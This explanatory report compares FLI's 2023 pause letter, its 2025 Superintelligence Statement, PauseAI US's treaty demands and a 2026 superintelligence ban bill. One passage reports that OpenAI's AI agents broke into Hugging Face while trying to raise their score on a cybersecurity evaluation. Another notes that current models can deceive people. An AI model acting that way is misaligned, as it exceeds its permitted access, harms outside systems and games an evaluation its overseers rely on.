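# PauseAI US and the Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter and 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

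## What the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement ask for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that has used policy advocacy, public campaigns and grants since 2014 to steer powerful technologies, above all AI, away from large-scale harm. The MIT professor Max Tegmark chairs it, and Anthony Aguirre is its chief executive. PauseAI US is a grassroots group, founded and led by Holly Elmore, that lobbies and organises for "an international treaty to pause frontier AI development", as Elmore puts it in FLI's profile *Holly Elmore*.

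"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies and regulators use the term for the largest and potentially riskiest models (Axios, *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, 2023). A training run is the computation that produces such a model from data.

FLI has twice gathered signatures for a halt to some AI development. The pause letter of March 2023 asked AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 asks for a ban on developing superintelligence, which nobody has yet built.

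### The pause letter, clause by clause

The letter is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote it with advice from the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The other signatories did not see the text until the institute asked them to sign.

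The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) calls on "all AI labs" to "immediately" stop training any system "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months.

The 2023 letter addresses "all AI labs", but very few could train anything beyond GPT-4 that year. FLI's FAQ describes the real addressees as "a very small pool of actors".

The 2023 letter asked for a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" but did not say how to measure power. FLI responded to this criticism by saying that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for the power of the resulting model, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, though it did not propose a number. A threshold would have made the demand workable, since a lab can estimate the computation before it starts a run but can only measure the model's abilities afterwards.

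The six months are a minimum. FLI's FAQ says the safety rules and institutions FLI wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" to build, so a six-month pause could only start that work. The FAQ also answers the worry about foreign competitors by saying that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. FLI could not have given that answer for a pause long enough to finish the work.

The 2023 letter has one sentence on verification, which says the pause should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". In March 2023, nobody outside the labs had a way to check whether they had paused. The closest the letter comes to proposing a mechanism is its call for "oversight and tracking" of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, which it lists among the things to build in parallel with the pause.

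The 2023 letter said governments "should step in and institute a moratorium" if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. It did not specify which governments should act or how long the moratorium should last.

Labs and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing the result. A system that followed the protocols would have to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is a very high bar, borrowed from criminal law, and the precedent in the letter's footnote is weaker: the OECD's AI principles only exclude "unreasonable safety risk". Developers were also to help policymakers set up

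- new regulators for AI, and the tracking of systems and computing power
- watermarking, to tell synthetic material from real and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

The pause proposed in the letter would have left most of the industry unaffected. Companies could keep selling GPT-4 and every other existing product, and labs could keep training models up to GPT-4's level. Research could also continue, though the signatories wanted it to concentrate on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy. FLI compared the proposal to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. In the FAQ, FLI also responds to people who thought it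 cared only about distant dangers by listing discrimination, misinformation and effects on labour among the harms it takes seriously.

### Signatures, replies and the end of the six months

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Someone had shared the letter on social media before FLI was ready, and false names, some added maliciously, got onto the list before FLI tightened its checks. The total passed 30,000 within six months and was 31,810 on FLI's page in August 2026.

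The leading labs did not agree to pause. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to it, telling the Hard Fork podcast that it was "not fully clear to me how you would do something like that" (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at an MIT event in April that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He also disputed an earlier draft's claim that OpenAI was already training GPT-5, saying, "We are not, and won't for some time" (Gizmodo). If so, OpenAI may have been close to doing what the letter asked, though it had promised nothing and outsiders had only Altman's word for it.

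Altman's position has since shifted. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and that he later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

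When the six months ended in September 2023, FLI called for regulation rather than a six-month extension. Its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI Development* (2023) recommends registering large accumulations of computing power, establishing a rigorous process for auditing powerful systems, and requiring licences to deploy them, which developers would get only by proving their systems safe, secure and ethical. A deployment licence would let a lab train a model but require it to get permission before release, whereas the letter's pause would have prevented the training itself. Aguirre argued for starting with regulation because governments had no means of halting development even if they wanted to: "The steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now."

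Tegmark told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause." By this account, the main goal was to make it respectable to ask whether AI development should slow down, and Tegmark thought the letter had succeeded overwhelmingly at that. Tegmark next wanted an equivalent for AI of the US Food and Drug Administration. Companies would have to wait until they could show that a system was safe, so the standards would lead to a pause on the riskiest work. Tegmark was speaking with hindsight, and such modest expectations are not evident from the word "immediately" in the letter, but the account fits what FLI asked for that month.

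Aguirre wrote in *The Pause Letter: One year later* (2024) that the labs had not paused and that "if anything they have sped up".

### The Superintelligence Statement

The Future of Life Institute released its second text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. The statement consists of a paragraph of context and a demand.

In its context paragraph, the 2025 statement concedes that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity". It then says that some companies have the stated goal of building superintelligence, AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", within the coming decade. It lists dangers ranging from economic obsolescence and loss of civil liberties to national security risks and human extinction. Its stated purpose is to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush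 to superintelligence.

FLI was not quite consistent about the definition of superintelligence. The launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), which now carries a later date on FLI's website, defines it as AI that can outperform all humans "at most cognitive tasks". A system that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and writing but stayed poor at visual reasoning might meet this definition but not the one in the statement.

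The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is a single sentence of 30 words. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in place until there is both "strong public buy-in" and a broad consensus among scientists that development "will be done safely and controllably".

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence sets two conditions for lifting the ban, scientific consensus and public buy-in, and both must be met. The ban is "not lifted before" then, so the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and a government could keep the ban even after both were met. The statement does not specify how many scientists make a consensus, from which fields, or who counts them. Nor does it specify whether buy-in would take a poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature, or in how many countries. The scientists would also have to judge a forecast that development *will*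 go safely, since the ban rules out building superintelligence first and testing it.

Signatories have read the sentence differently. Russell, who signed both texts, said in the press release that "this is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Tegmark said in the same release that experts "want to ban it". Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger who also signed, treated the test as a level of risk, writing in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) that the chance of everyone dying should be "not zero, but far lower than it is now". The text sets no acceptable level of risk, so it is compatible with all three positions.

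The statement's signatories drew as much attention as its demand. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI; the American conservatives Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; the retired admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; evangelical leaders and a papal adviser on AI; and Prince Harry and Meghan. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* (2025) also lists eight Nobel laureates, seven former members of Congress from both parties, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that organised its own statement on extinction risk in 2023, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

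Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) reported more than 800 signatures at the launch, along with a US opinion poll commissioned by FLI, and noted that the 2023 call for a pause had been largely ignored. By the end of October the count was close to 65,000. On 26 July 2026 the Statement's site showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. In August 2026, FLI's list of its open letters showed 134,015 for the same text. The last two figures are hard to reconcile. The lower one is safer to use because it comes from the page where people sign, which also shows where some of the signatures came from.

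### From a short halt to a conditional ban

A lab that wanted to comply with the 2023 letter could have compared its next training run with GPT-4 and cancelled the run if it would produce a more powerful system. The comparison was rough, but GPT-4 at least existed as a reference point. The 2025 statement is harder to apply, because a lab would first have had to decide whether its current work counted as "the development of superintelligence".

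That phrase allows two readings. On the wide reading, a company that has announced superintelligence as its goal is already developing it and should stop its frontier work now. On the narrow reading, the ban applies only to a system that would be superintelligent, and the company can carry on until it gets close. FLI's launch material favours the narrow reading. In it, Hardin wrote that the signatories were calling for controllable tools "rather than slowing down AI development", which had been the purpose of the 2023 letter. Even on the narrow reading, someone must decide when a company is getting close, but the Statement sets no compute threshold and names no body to make that decision.

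The Statement is much stricter than the letter about when a halt can end. The letter's pause could end after six months, whether or not anyone had written a safety protocol. The Statement's prohibition has no end date and stays until its conditions are met, so the burden falls on those who want to build. The 2023 letter had already argued for developing powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", but as part of its case for a six-month pause. Two and a half years later, the Statement made something close to that condition its main demand.

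The Statement omits the letter's proposals for audits, liability rules, tracking of computing power and, as a fallback, a government moratorium. It also drops the letter's addressee. CBS News (2025), in *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now*, described the text as "squarely aimed" at Google, OpenAI and Meta, but the demand names no company or government. A prohibition presumably needs governments, and the Statement leaves open which ones and by what law. Its brevity probably helped FLI assemble its coalition, since Bannon and Rice would have had more to disagree about if it had listed new regulators.

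FLI has also made a more recent request than the Statement. On 28 September 2026, its policy director responded to a joint declaration by heads of state on frontier AI, and the response's title makes a demand: *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026). Recursive self-improvement means using AI systems to build better AI systems. FLI is again asking companies to act immediately, on something they can do with the models they already have.

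## How PauseAI US took up the letter and backed the statement

### From the letter to a campaign

Holly Elmore wrote on her blog that she "got the name 'pause'" for her campaign from FLI's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. She was replying to a reader who asked how PauseAI differed from FLI, and added that the polls after the letter, which found wide agreement with a pause, had inspired her.

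Elmore had a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard, where she had also spent six years organising for effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited money and time. She then researched the welfare of wild animals at the think tank Rethink Priorities, but came to doubt that this was a promising cause. In a July 2023 funding request on Manifund, a website where people raise money for charitable projects, she explained that she was ready to switch when the idea of a pause "burst into the Overton window", the range of policies that people regard as acceptable to propose in public.

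Elmore says she had expected somebody else to run a public campaign for a pause, then found that nobody was doing it. She wrote in her Manifund request that this was because the groups already working on AI risk had committed to other strategies and were "generally reluctant to engage a popular audience with requests for action", and that some opposed popular messages on principle because such messages lack nuance.

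Elmore asked for $85,000 to cover six months, including $50,000 for salary. An organisation was only a possibility at that point. She planned to copy the environmental and anti-nuclear movements by building a base of "medium-information" voters, people who are not experts but understand the main issues and give a cause its political weight. Her ideas for reaching them included an online forum, press articles, demonstrations and lawsuits against AI labs. She did not want to ask these voters to deal with alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. She thought "pause until it's safe" was simple enough to spread. That slogan set no length for the pause, so Elmore had dropped the letter's six-month figure within four months of its publication.

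In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, Elmore recalled that her first protest was at Meta's building in San Francisco. It opposed the open-sourcing of large language models, which means publishing them so that anyone can download and modify them. This target already differed from FLI's, since the pause letter left labs free to release the models they had. The second protest, in a San Francisco park, was one of seven around the world aimed at the British government's AI safety summit. Elmore said the messages before the summit had alternated between safety and reassuring industry, and the protesters wanted the summit to stay on safety.

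### Two organisations with nearly the same name

In the Netherlands, Joep Meindertsma had independently taken the same name from the letter, and Elmore met him after she had started protesting. Meindertsma's organisation is PauseAI Global, which usually calls itself just PauseAI. It began campaigning in 2023 and, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*, has been a Dutch foundation since 13 February 2024. It has groups in more than 15 countries. Elmore's organisation, PauseAI US, has its own website, staff and board.

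*Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a 2026 appeal for funds by da Rui and Fournes of PauseAI Global, begins with a note that it does not cover PauseAI US, "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach". Da Rui and Fournes want PauseAI Global's protests to be "solution-oriented and mainstream-coded" and to show politicians how many people care. Elmore is more confrontational, at least on her personal blog, where she wrote several posts in June 2026 defending "callouts", her public criticism of people who side with AI companies. This may be the difference in approach that da Rui and Fournes had in mind, but that is only a guess.

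Outsiders have not always distinguished PauseAI US from PauseAI Global. When FLI's podcast hosted Elmore in February 2024, the episode notes, Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting* (2024), directed listeners to PauseAI Global's website to read about her work. The two may have been less distinct then, as the Dutch foundation was two weeks old. But because outsiders can mix them up, a newsletter or a signature under the name "PauseAI" is not, by itself, evidence about PauseAI US.

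### What FLI's funding amounts to

In the same reply to a reader, Elmore called PauseAI and FLI "completely independent orgs" and disclosed that FLI funds both PauseAI US and PauseAI Global.

The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a recommended grant of $200,000, with Elmore as the primary investigator. FLI published that record on 12 May 2026 but probably made the decision about a year earlier. The project description matches, word for word, an entry under the Future of Life Institute's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, a grant programme with a first deadline in February 2025 and decisions planned for that June. If FLI kept to this timetable, it chose to fund PauseAI US a few months before it released the Superintelligence Statement.

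The programme had up to $5 million for projects that would organise the public, or particular groups such as unions and churches, around AI. Applicants competed in an open call, and outside experts reviewed the proposals in confidence. FLI preferred projects with professional organisers and listed large protests among the projects it might fund. It warned that requests for "general support" of an existing organisation were unlikely to succeed. For projects lasting several years, FLI would award only the first year's funding at the start, and later payments would depend on satisfactory progress.

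FLI gave PauseAI US a grant to raise public awareness and build community engagement around one message: "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe." This is broader than the Superintelligence Statement, because a system can be powerful and dangerous long before it outperforms all humans at nearly everything. FLI therefore funded a message stricter than the demand it was about to publish under its own name. The grant was not an endorsement of PauseAI US's treaty. FLI need not share every aim of every group it funds, and the same programme also paid for a platform for labour unions, a project on parents' worries about chatbots and a survey of Buddhist interest in AI safety.

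Elmore did not say how much FLI gave PauseAI Global. Da Rui and Fournes said everything that organisation had achieved since 2023 had cost under $600,000, so FLI's share must have been modest. For comparison, FLI planned to spend up to $8 million on a single advertising campaign in 2026, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026).

The order of events suggests that FLI's money did not buy PauseAI US's position. Elmore was already campaigning for an open-ended moratorium in July 2023, when she was living on a gift from Greg Colbourn that covered two months of expenses. She had applied for funding elsewhere and started an online fundraiser, but she listed no other funders.

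If PauseAI US hopes for more money from FLI, it has a reason to avoid quarreling with FLI in public, for instance over whether the Statement's demands go far enough. The strength of that reason depends on how much of its budget the $200,000 grant makes up and how easily Elmore could replace it. There is no sign that FLI has used this leverage or has any say in how PauseAI US is run. The description "completely independent" seems accurate for the group's decision-making but too strong for its finances.

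### Support for the Superintelligence Statement

PauseAI Global openly backed the Statement. Its November 2025 newsletter, *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*, called the Statement's demand "closely aligned" with PauseAI's own, reported that "many of us within PauseAI have signed", and urged readers to sign it too. It also recommended a video about the Statement and advertised a contest run by FLI's Anthony Aguirre.

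"Closely aligned" is a fair description. Da Rui and Fournes write that PauseAI Global's ultimate goal is to have no superintelligence unless people know how to keep it safe and under control, which is close to the first of the Statement's two conditions. Publicly, PauseAI Global asks for a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, a wider category than superintelligence.

There is much less evidence for PauseAI US. Elmore reportedly signed the Statement, but the source is a passing remark in an online discussion by someone arguing about which camp PauseAI belongs to. Her views make the claim plausible, and it is likely true, but it has not been confirmed against FLI's list of signatories. Even if she did sign, a personal signature would not show that PauseAI US had adopted the Statement or asked its members to sign it.

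We found no post, email, podcast episode or event in which PauseAI US promoted the Statement. This is weak evidence that there was none, because campaign groups do much of their promotion in emails to members and on social media, which are hard to trace a year later. The Statement was also big news in October 2025, so it would be surprising if a group that lobbies for a pause had ignored it. PauseAI Global's newsletter can't show whether PauseAI US promoted the Statement, because each organisation speaks only for itself.

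### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Firmer evidence comes from March 2026, when a coalition that included FLI issued *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Hardin reported that the coalition's members wrote it over several in-person workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Most of its 33 principles cover matters the Superintelligence Statement leaves out, such as protecting children from manipulative chatbots, labelling AI-generated content, preventing monopolies and making executives criminally liable for catastrophic harm. Its endorsers are as mixed as the Statement's and include several of the same people, among them Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck and Susan Rice. Unions and religious groups joined as organisations.

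One principle, headed "No Superintelligence Race", repeats the Statement's demand in slightly weaker terms. The Statement requires scientific consensus that superintelligence *will* be developed safely and controllably, while the Declaration requires consensus that it *can* be. Scientists might agree that a safe method exists but doubt that companies in a hurry would use it. That would satisfy the Declaration's condition but not the Statement's. The Declaration also says development should be prohibited "until" the conditions hold, which suggests that the ban would then end. The Statement's phrase "not lifted before" does not suggest this. The drafters may not have intended either difference.

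Other principles in the Declaration go beyond the Statement. Developers would need an independent review before building a highly autonomous system unless it was obvious that people could control it, and nobody would be allowed to design systems that replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist being shut down. A lab could break these rules well before it reached superintelligence. Still, the Declaration does not call for a general pause on frontier AI or for a treaty, so any PauseAI organisation that endorsed it was supporting weaker demands than its own.

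The organisation listed as "Pause AI", with a space and no country, appears to be PauseAI US. Elmore is among the individual endorsers, with her affiliation spelled the same way. Two of her colleagues are also listed: Felix De Simone, the organising director of PauseAI US, and Nathan Metzger, a volunteer and board member. Neither Meindertsma nor Maxime Fournes, who co-wrote PauseAI Global's funding appeal, was on the list as of May 2026. The project's American setting also suggests that the endorser was PauseAI US.

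This evidence is not conclusive, though. Anthony Bailey, a software developer, also gave "Pause AI" as an affiliation, so Elmore was not the only person to use that spelling. People from PauseAI groups in Australia, Germany, Romania, Spain and the UK endorsed the Declaration as individuals, and PauseAI Spain has its own entry among the organisations. Somebody at PauseAI Global could have submitted the unmarked entry, or the organisers could have meant it to cover the whole movement.

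Elmore, De Simone and Metzger of PauseAI US individually endorsed a prohibition on superintelligence with nearly the same two conditions as the Statement's. None of the three attached any reservations, though at least one other endorser, the Project Liberty Institute, added a note saying that some provisions on liability and competition still needed work.

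## Where the demands of PauseAI US go further

### What PauseAI US asks for

PauseAI US has set out its policy in three short, undated online profiles. On Idealist, a website for volunteering and non-profit jobs, it asks for government regulation of the chips that the most powerful AI needs, a halt to training runs "above a threshold of computing power", and enough international cooperation that no company or country builds unsafe AI. On Every.org, a donation website, it specifies that this cooperation should be a treaty to pause frontier development. According to Elmore's profile at the Future of Life Institute, the pause would last until "representative oversight" is in place and further development can be done safely.

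Part of the Every.org page is probably from after July 2025, when the US Senate voted down "preemption", a plan to stop American states from regulating AI. The page says 500 calls from the group's supporters helped defeat the plan. The other two profiles are harder to date, but they are consistent with each other, so the missing dates matter mainly for small differences in wording.

One of those differences does affect the comparison with FLI. PauseAI US usually speaks of "frontier AI", which covers the best models that companies are training now. But its fundraiser on Every.org gives the goal as "not building superhuman AI until we understand how to control it", and also talks about not building AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person across most tasks) while that is dangerous. The goal for superhuman AI is close to the Superintelligence Statement, and a reader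 who saw only the fundraiser could reasonably conclude that the two demands were the same. The treaty, the compute threshold and the group's name all point to the wider demand on frontier AI, so the narrower wording is probably shorthand for donors.

The chip rules and the compute threshold work together. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. A government that knows who holds the chips also knows who could do a very large training run, and can check on those few. Otherwise it would have to rely on companies to report their own training runs. PauseAI US says people could keep using AI systems below the threshold during the pause, but it doesn't say where the threshold should be.

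### The three positions compared

| | Pause letter (2023) | Superintelligence Statement (2025) | PauseAI US (undated profiles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence | Frontier development, including training runs above a compute threshold |
| When the halt starts | Immediately | Not stated | Not stated; a treaty would have to set a date |
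| What ends it | Time: at least six months | Not before scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | Safe development and representative oversight |
| Who must act | AI labs, with governments as a fallback | Not stated | Governments |
| Does it bind? | No, unless governments impose a moratorium | A prohibition would, but the text names no law or treaty | Yes, on countries that join the treaty |
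| Enforcement | "Public and verifiable", with no method | Not stated | Regulation of AI chips; no inspectorate or penalties named |

PauseAI US goes further than the Statement mainly by seeking to halt work that companies are doing today, which the Statement can be read as allowing. Its main difference from the 2023 letter is that it wants governments to impose the pause from the start, whereas FLI first asked the labs to pause voluntarily and called on governments to step in only if they refused.

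PauseAI US and the 2023 letter differ less on the length of a pause than they appear to. The letter called for a pause of "at least" six months, so a lab that stopped for ten years would have complied. PauseAI US adds a reason to continue the pause after six months.

The 2023 letter was also more urgent. It called for an immediate stop to training, which the labs could have done the same week. The treaty PauseAI US seeks would have to be negotiated, signed and ratified, and labs could do a good deal of training in the meantime.

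On public consent, the Statement asks for more than PauseAI US does, because it makes "strong public buy-in" a separate condition. PauseAI US asks for "representative oversight", which gives people a say through their representatives, but a legislature can oversee a technology that most of its voters would rather not have. The group thinks the public is on its side and claims to speak for the 70% of Americans who want a pause, but its two stated conditions would stay the same if that majority changed its mind or lost interest. Oversight does have to continue for as long as development does, whereas buy-in might be a single vote.

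### One training run under all three

Suppose a company plans to train a model stronger than any in existence. It expects the model to be an excellent programmer and a useful research assistant, but does not call it superintelligent.

Under the letter, the company would have to cancel or postpone training because the model would be more powerful than GPT-4, which is the letter's only test. Once six months had passed, the company could start. GPT-4 was the most advanced model in March 2023, but many companies have since passed it, so the same wording today would stop a much larger part of the industry than FLI had in mind.

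The Statement doesn't make clear whether its prohibition covers a company's training run for a new model. The definition of superintelligence depends on what a system can do, not on what the company calls it, and nobody can be sure what the model will be able to do until it exists. If the company believes the model will fall well short of outperforming all humans, it can argue that the prohibition doesn't apply. An opponent can reply that the company plans to use the model to help build its successor, and the successor after that, so the run is already part of developing superintelligence. Both arguments are consistent with the text.

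PauseAI US would have the company compare its planned computation with the threshold. If the run is above it, the run does not happen until the two conditions hold. This is a test that the company can apply in advance, with some arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model and tokens are the fragments of text that it learns from. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × 10^25 operations. Since PauseAI US has not named a threshold, nobody can say whether this run would be allowed. If the line were at 10^25, a figure that other proposals use, the run would be six times too large.

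But a compute threshold measures the computation used to train a model, which is only loosely related to what the model can do. If the company found a training method that was ten times as efficient, it could build an equally capable model with 6 × 10^24 operations and stay under the threshold. The pause in the letter would still cover this model, because it was defined by how powerful a system is, but a compute threshold on its own would not. PauseAI US could answer that it wants to pause frontier development as a whole, and that the threshold is only one way to do that. Governments would then have to lower the threshold as training methods improved, or add a test of what models can do.

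### Would PauseAI US want America to stop first?

PauseAI US calls for a treaty under which countries would halt together. It is unclear from the group's profiles whether it would also want a unilateral pause, in which one country or company stops whether or not others follow. Its Idealist profile lists a halt to large training runs alongside international cooperation, without making either conditional on the other. The group also trains volunteers to visit American lawmakers and "demand a pause". Those lawmakers could impose a domestic pause through ordinary legislation, but they can't make a treaty on their own. A purely American pause would therefore be compatible with what PauseAI US asks for, though it is not the group's stated goal.

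There is less evidence of Elmore's personal position. In 2023 she campaigned for "pause until it's safe", a slogan that does not depend on what China or anyone else does. Her first protest targeted one company, Meta, for publishing its models, which would have been an unlikely place to start for someone who thought restraint was pointless unless everyone joined in. The slogan and the protest suggest that Elmore would accept a unilateral pause, but this is an inference, and neither commits PauseAI US to anything. Her FLI profile mentions only the treaty.

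The leaders of the big labs have been clearer that they would want others to pause too. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, collects some of their remarks from early 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries also slowed. For people with this view, a pause is acceptable only with a treaty. But someone who thinks the next frontier model might be catastrophic would consider it worthwhile to stop one country's labs even if the others carry on, especially when that country has most of the leading ones.

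Some companies have made promises that come closer to a unilateral pause. Bernie Sanders's Senate office announced his superintelligence bill on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which quoted commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards. The release also claimed that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to back up these commitments, which is a little harsh on OpenAI if, as Altman said, it paused training after the Hugging Face break-in. Each company judges its own models and decides when its condition is met, and PauseAI US wants to take that decision away from them.

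### How a treaty might work

PauseAI US does not explain in these profiles how its treaty would work. PauseAI Global, which publishes as PauseAI (2024), has a more detailed proposal, and the version of 9 October 2024 shows what such a treaty could contain. None of the details below is a demand of PauseAI US.

Governments would negotiate the treaty at a summit, and all members of the United Nations would sign it. They would set up an international AI safety agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. A developer would need the agency's approval before training a model above a certain size and again before deploying it. The suggested threshold is very low, around one billion parameters, so university groups and small firms would have to apply as well as the frontier labs.

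Above that comes a much stricter limit. Nobody could train a general-purpose system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety could be guaranteed. A system would count as more powerful if it met any one of three tests:

- more than 10^12 parameters
- more than 10^25 operations in training
- capabilities that people expect to exceed GPT-4's.

The imagined company's run, at 6 × 10^25 operations, would fail the second test. The efficient version, at 6 × 10^24, would pass it but fail the third, so PauseAI Global's proposal accounts for better training methods. However, the third test requires someone to predict a model's abilities before it exists, which a compute threshold was supposed to make unnecessary. Narrow systems, such as software that recognises cancer in medical images, would be exempt.

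To find hidden training runs, inspectors would visit data centres, AI developers and chip factories. Governments would also track chips, watch for unusual electricity use, trace funding and reward whistleblowers. PauseAI Global thinks this is feasible because so few companies make advanced chips, but it expects enforcement to get harder as hardware and algorithms improve. Dangerous models might one day cost a few thousand dollars to train, perhaps on consumer machines, and inspecting large data centres would no longer be enough. For that case, the proposal considers restricting hardware improvements and the publication of more efficient training algorithms. Those limits would be far more intrusive than anything in FLI's two texts, and enforcing a pause could become much more work if it lasted for decades.

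The pause could be permanent. PauseAI Global accepts that alignment may be unsolvable, and says that in that case nobody should ever train such systems. PauseAI US has not said this in its profiles, but its condition for ending the pause has the same implication, because the pause would never end if nobody learned to develop frontier AI safely.

The proposal's weakest point is that it calls for every UN member to sign but has no plan for a large country that refuses. PauseAI Global says individual countries, above all the United States, "can and should" pause now without waiting for every UN member to sign, but it doubts that any of them would accept a long disadvantage if the rest did not follow.

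### A ban and a pause in one bill

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines a prohibition similar to FLI's with a pause similar to PauseAI US's. Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily stop the most advanced development, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations.

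According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban AI that outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, as well as AI that could devise and execute a plan to destroy or disempower humanity. "Most" is a lower bar than the Statement's "essentially all", so the bill would forbid some systems that the Statement would not. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary that Sanders and Casar published before the bill's text, set the bar lower still. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance and systems that could easily be modified to do so. If Stan's description is exact, matching human performance is no longer enough for a system to be banned.

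The pause applies to systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, the same threshold as in PauseAI Global's proposal. It would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The imagined company would therefore have to stop its run of 6 × 10^25 operations immediately. Later it would need a charter from the department, as Stan describes. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before release. Even a charter would not allow a model that outperformed people in most domains.

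Reports differ on one potentially important provision of the bill. Roll Call describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify their own functions. Stan, working from the bill's official summary, calls self-modification a warning sign to watch for. Today's models can already deceive people in some circumstances, so a ban on that ability might cover products now on sale, while a duty to watch for it would be much milder.

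The bill's ban on superintelligence is stricter than what PauseAI US wants, because it has no conditions for ending, whereas PauseAI US would let development resume once it was safe. But the bill's pause on advanced AI is easier to end than the one PauseAI US wants, because a department can hire staff and write rules before anyone has found out how to make frontier models safe. An administration that wanted the pause over could write weak rules quickly.

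The bill would also start with a unilateral pause, stopping American companies while the new department worked with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, had objected to a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement. Sanders does not seem to think America can succeed alone. He told Cappelletti that avoiding the most dangerous AI would require cooperation with China, and compared that cooperation to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union.

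In March 2026 Sanders had introduced a separate bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) to halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. The press release for it quoted the fallback demand in FLI's 2023 letter, which was for a government moratorium. That bill would not have affected the company's training run if the company already had the chips and a building to put them in.

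PauseAI US has no known public position on the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The supporters Cappelletti named were individual employees of AI companies, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind. A petition on Resistbot's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!* page asks senators to co-sponsor the bill, but a private individual started it. The Alliance for Secure AI, which is worried about superintelligence, praised the two sponsors but did not back the bill and asked for "a more measured approach".

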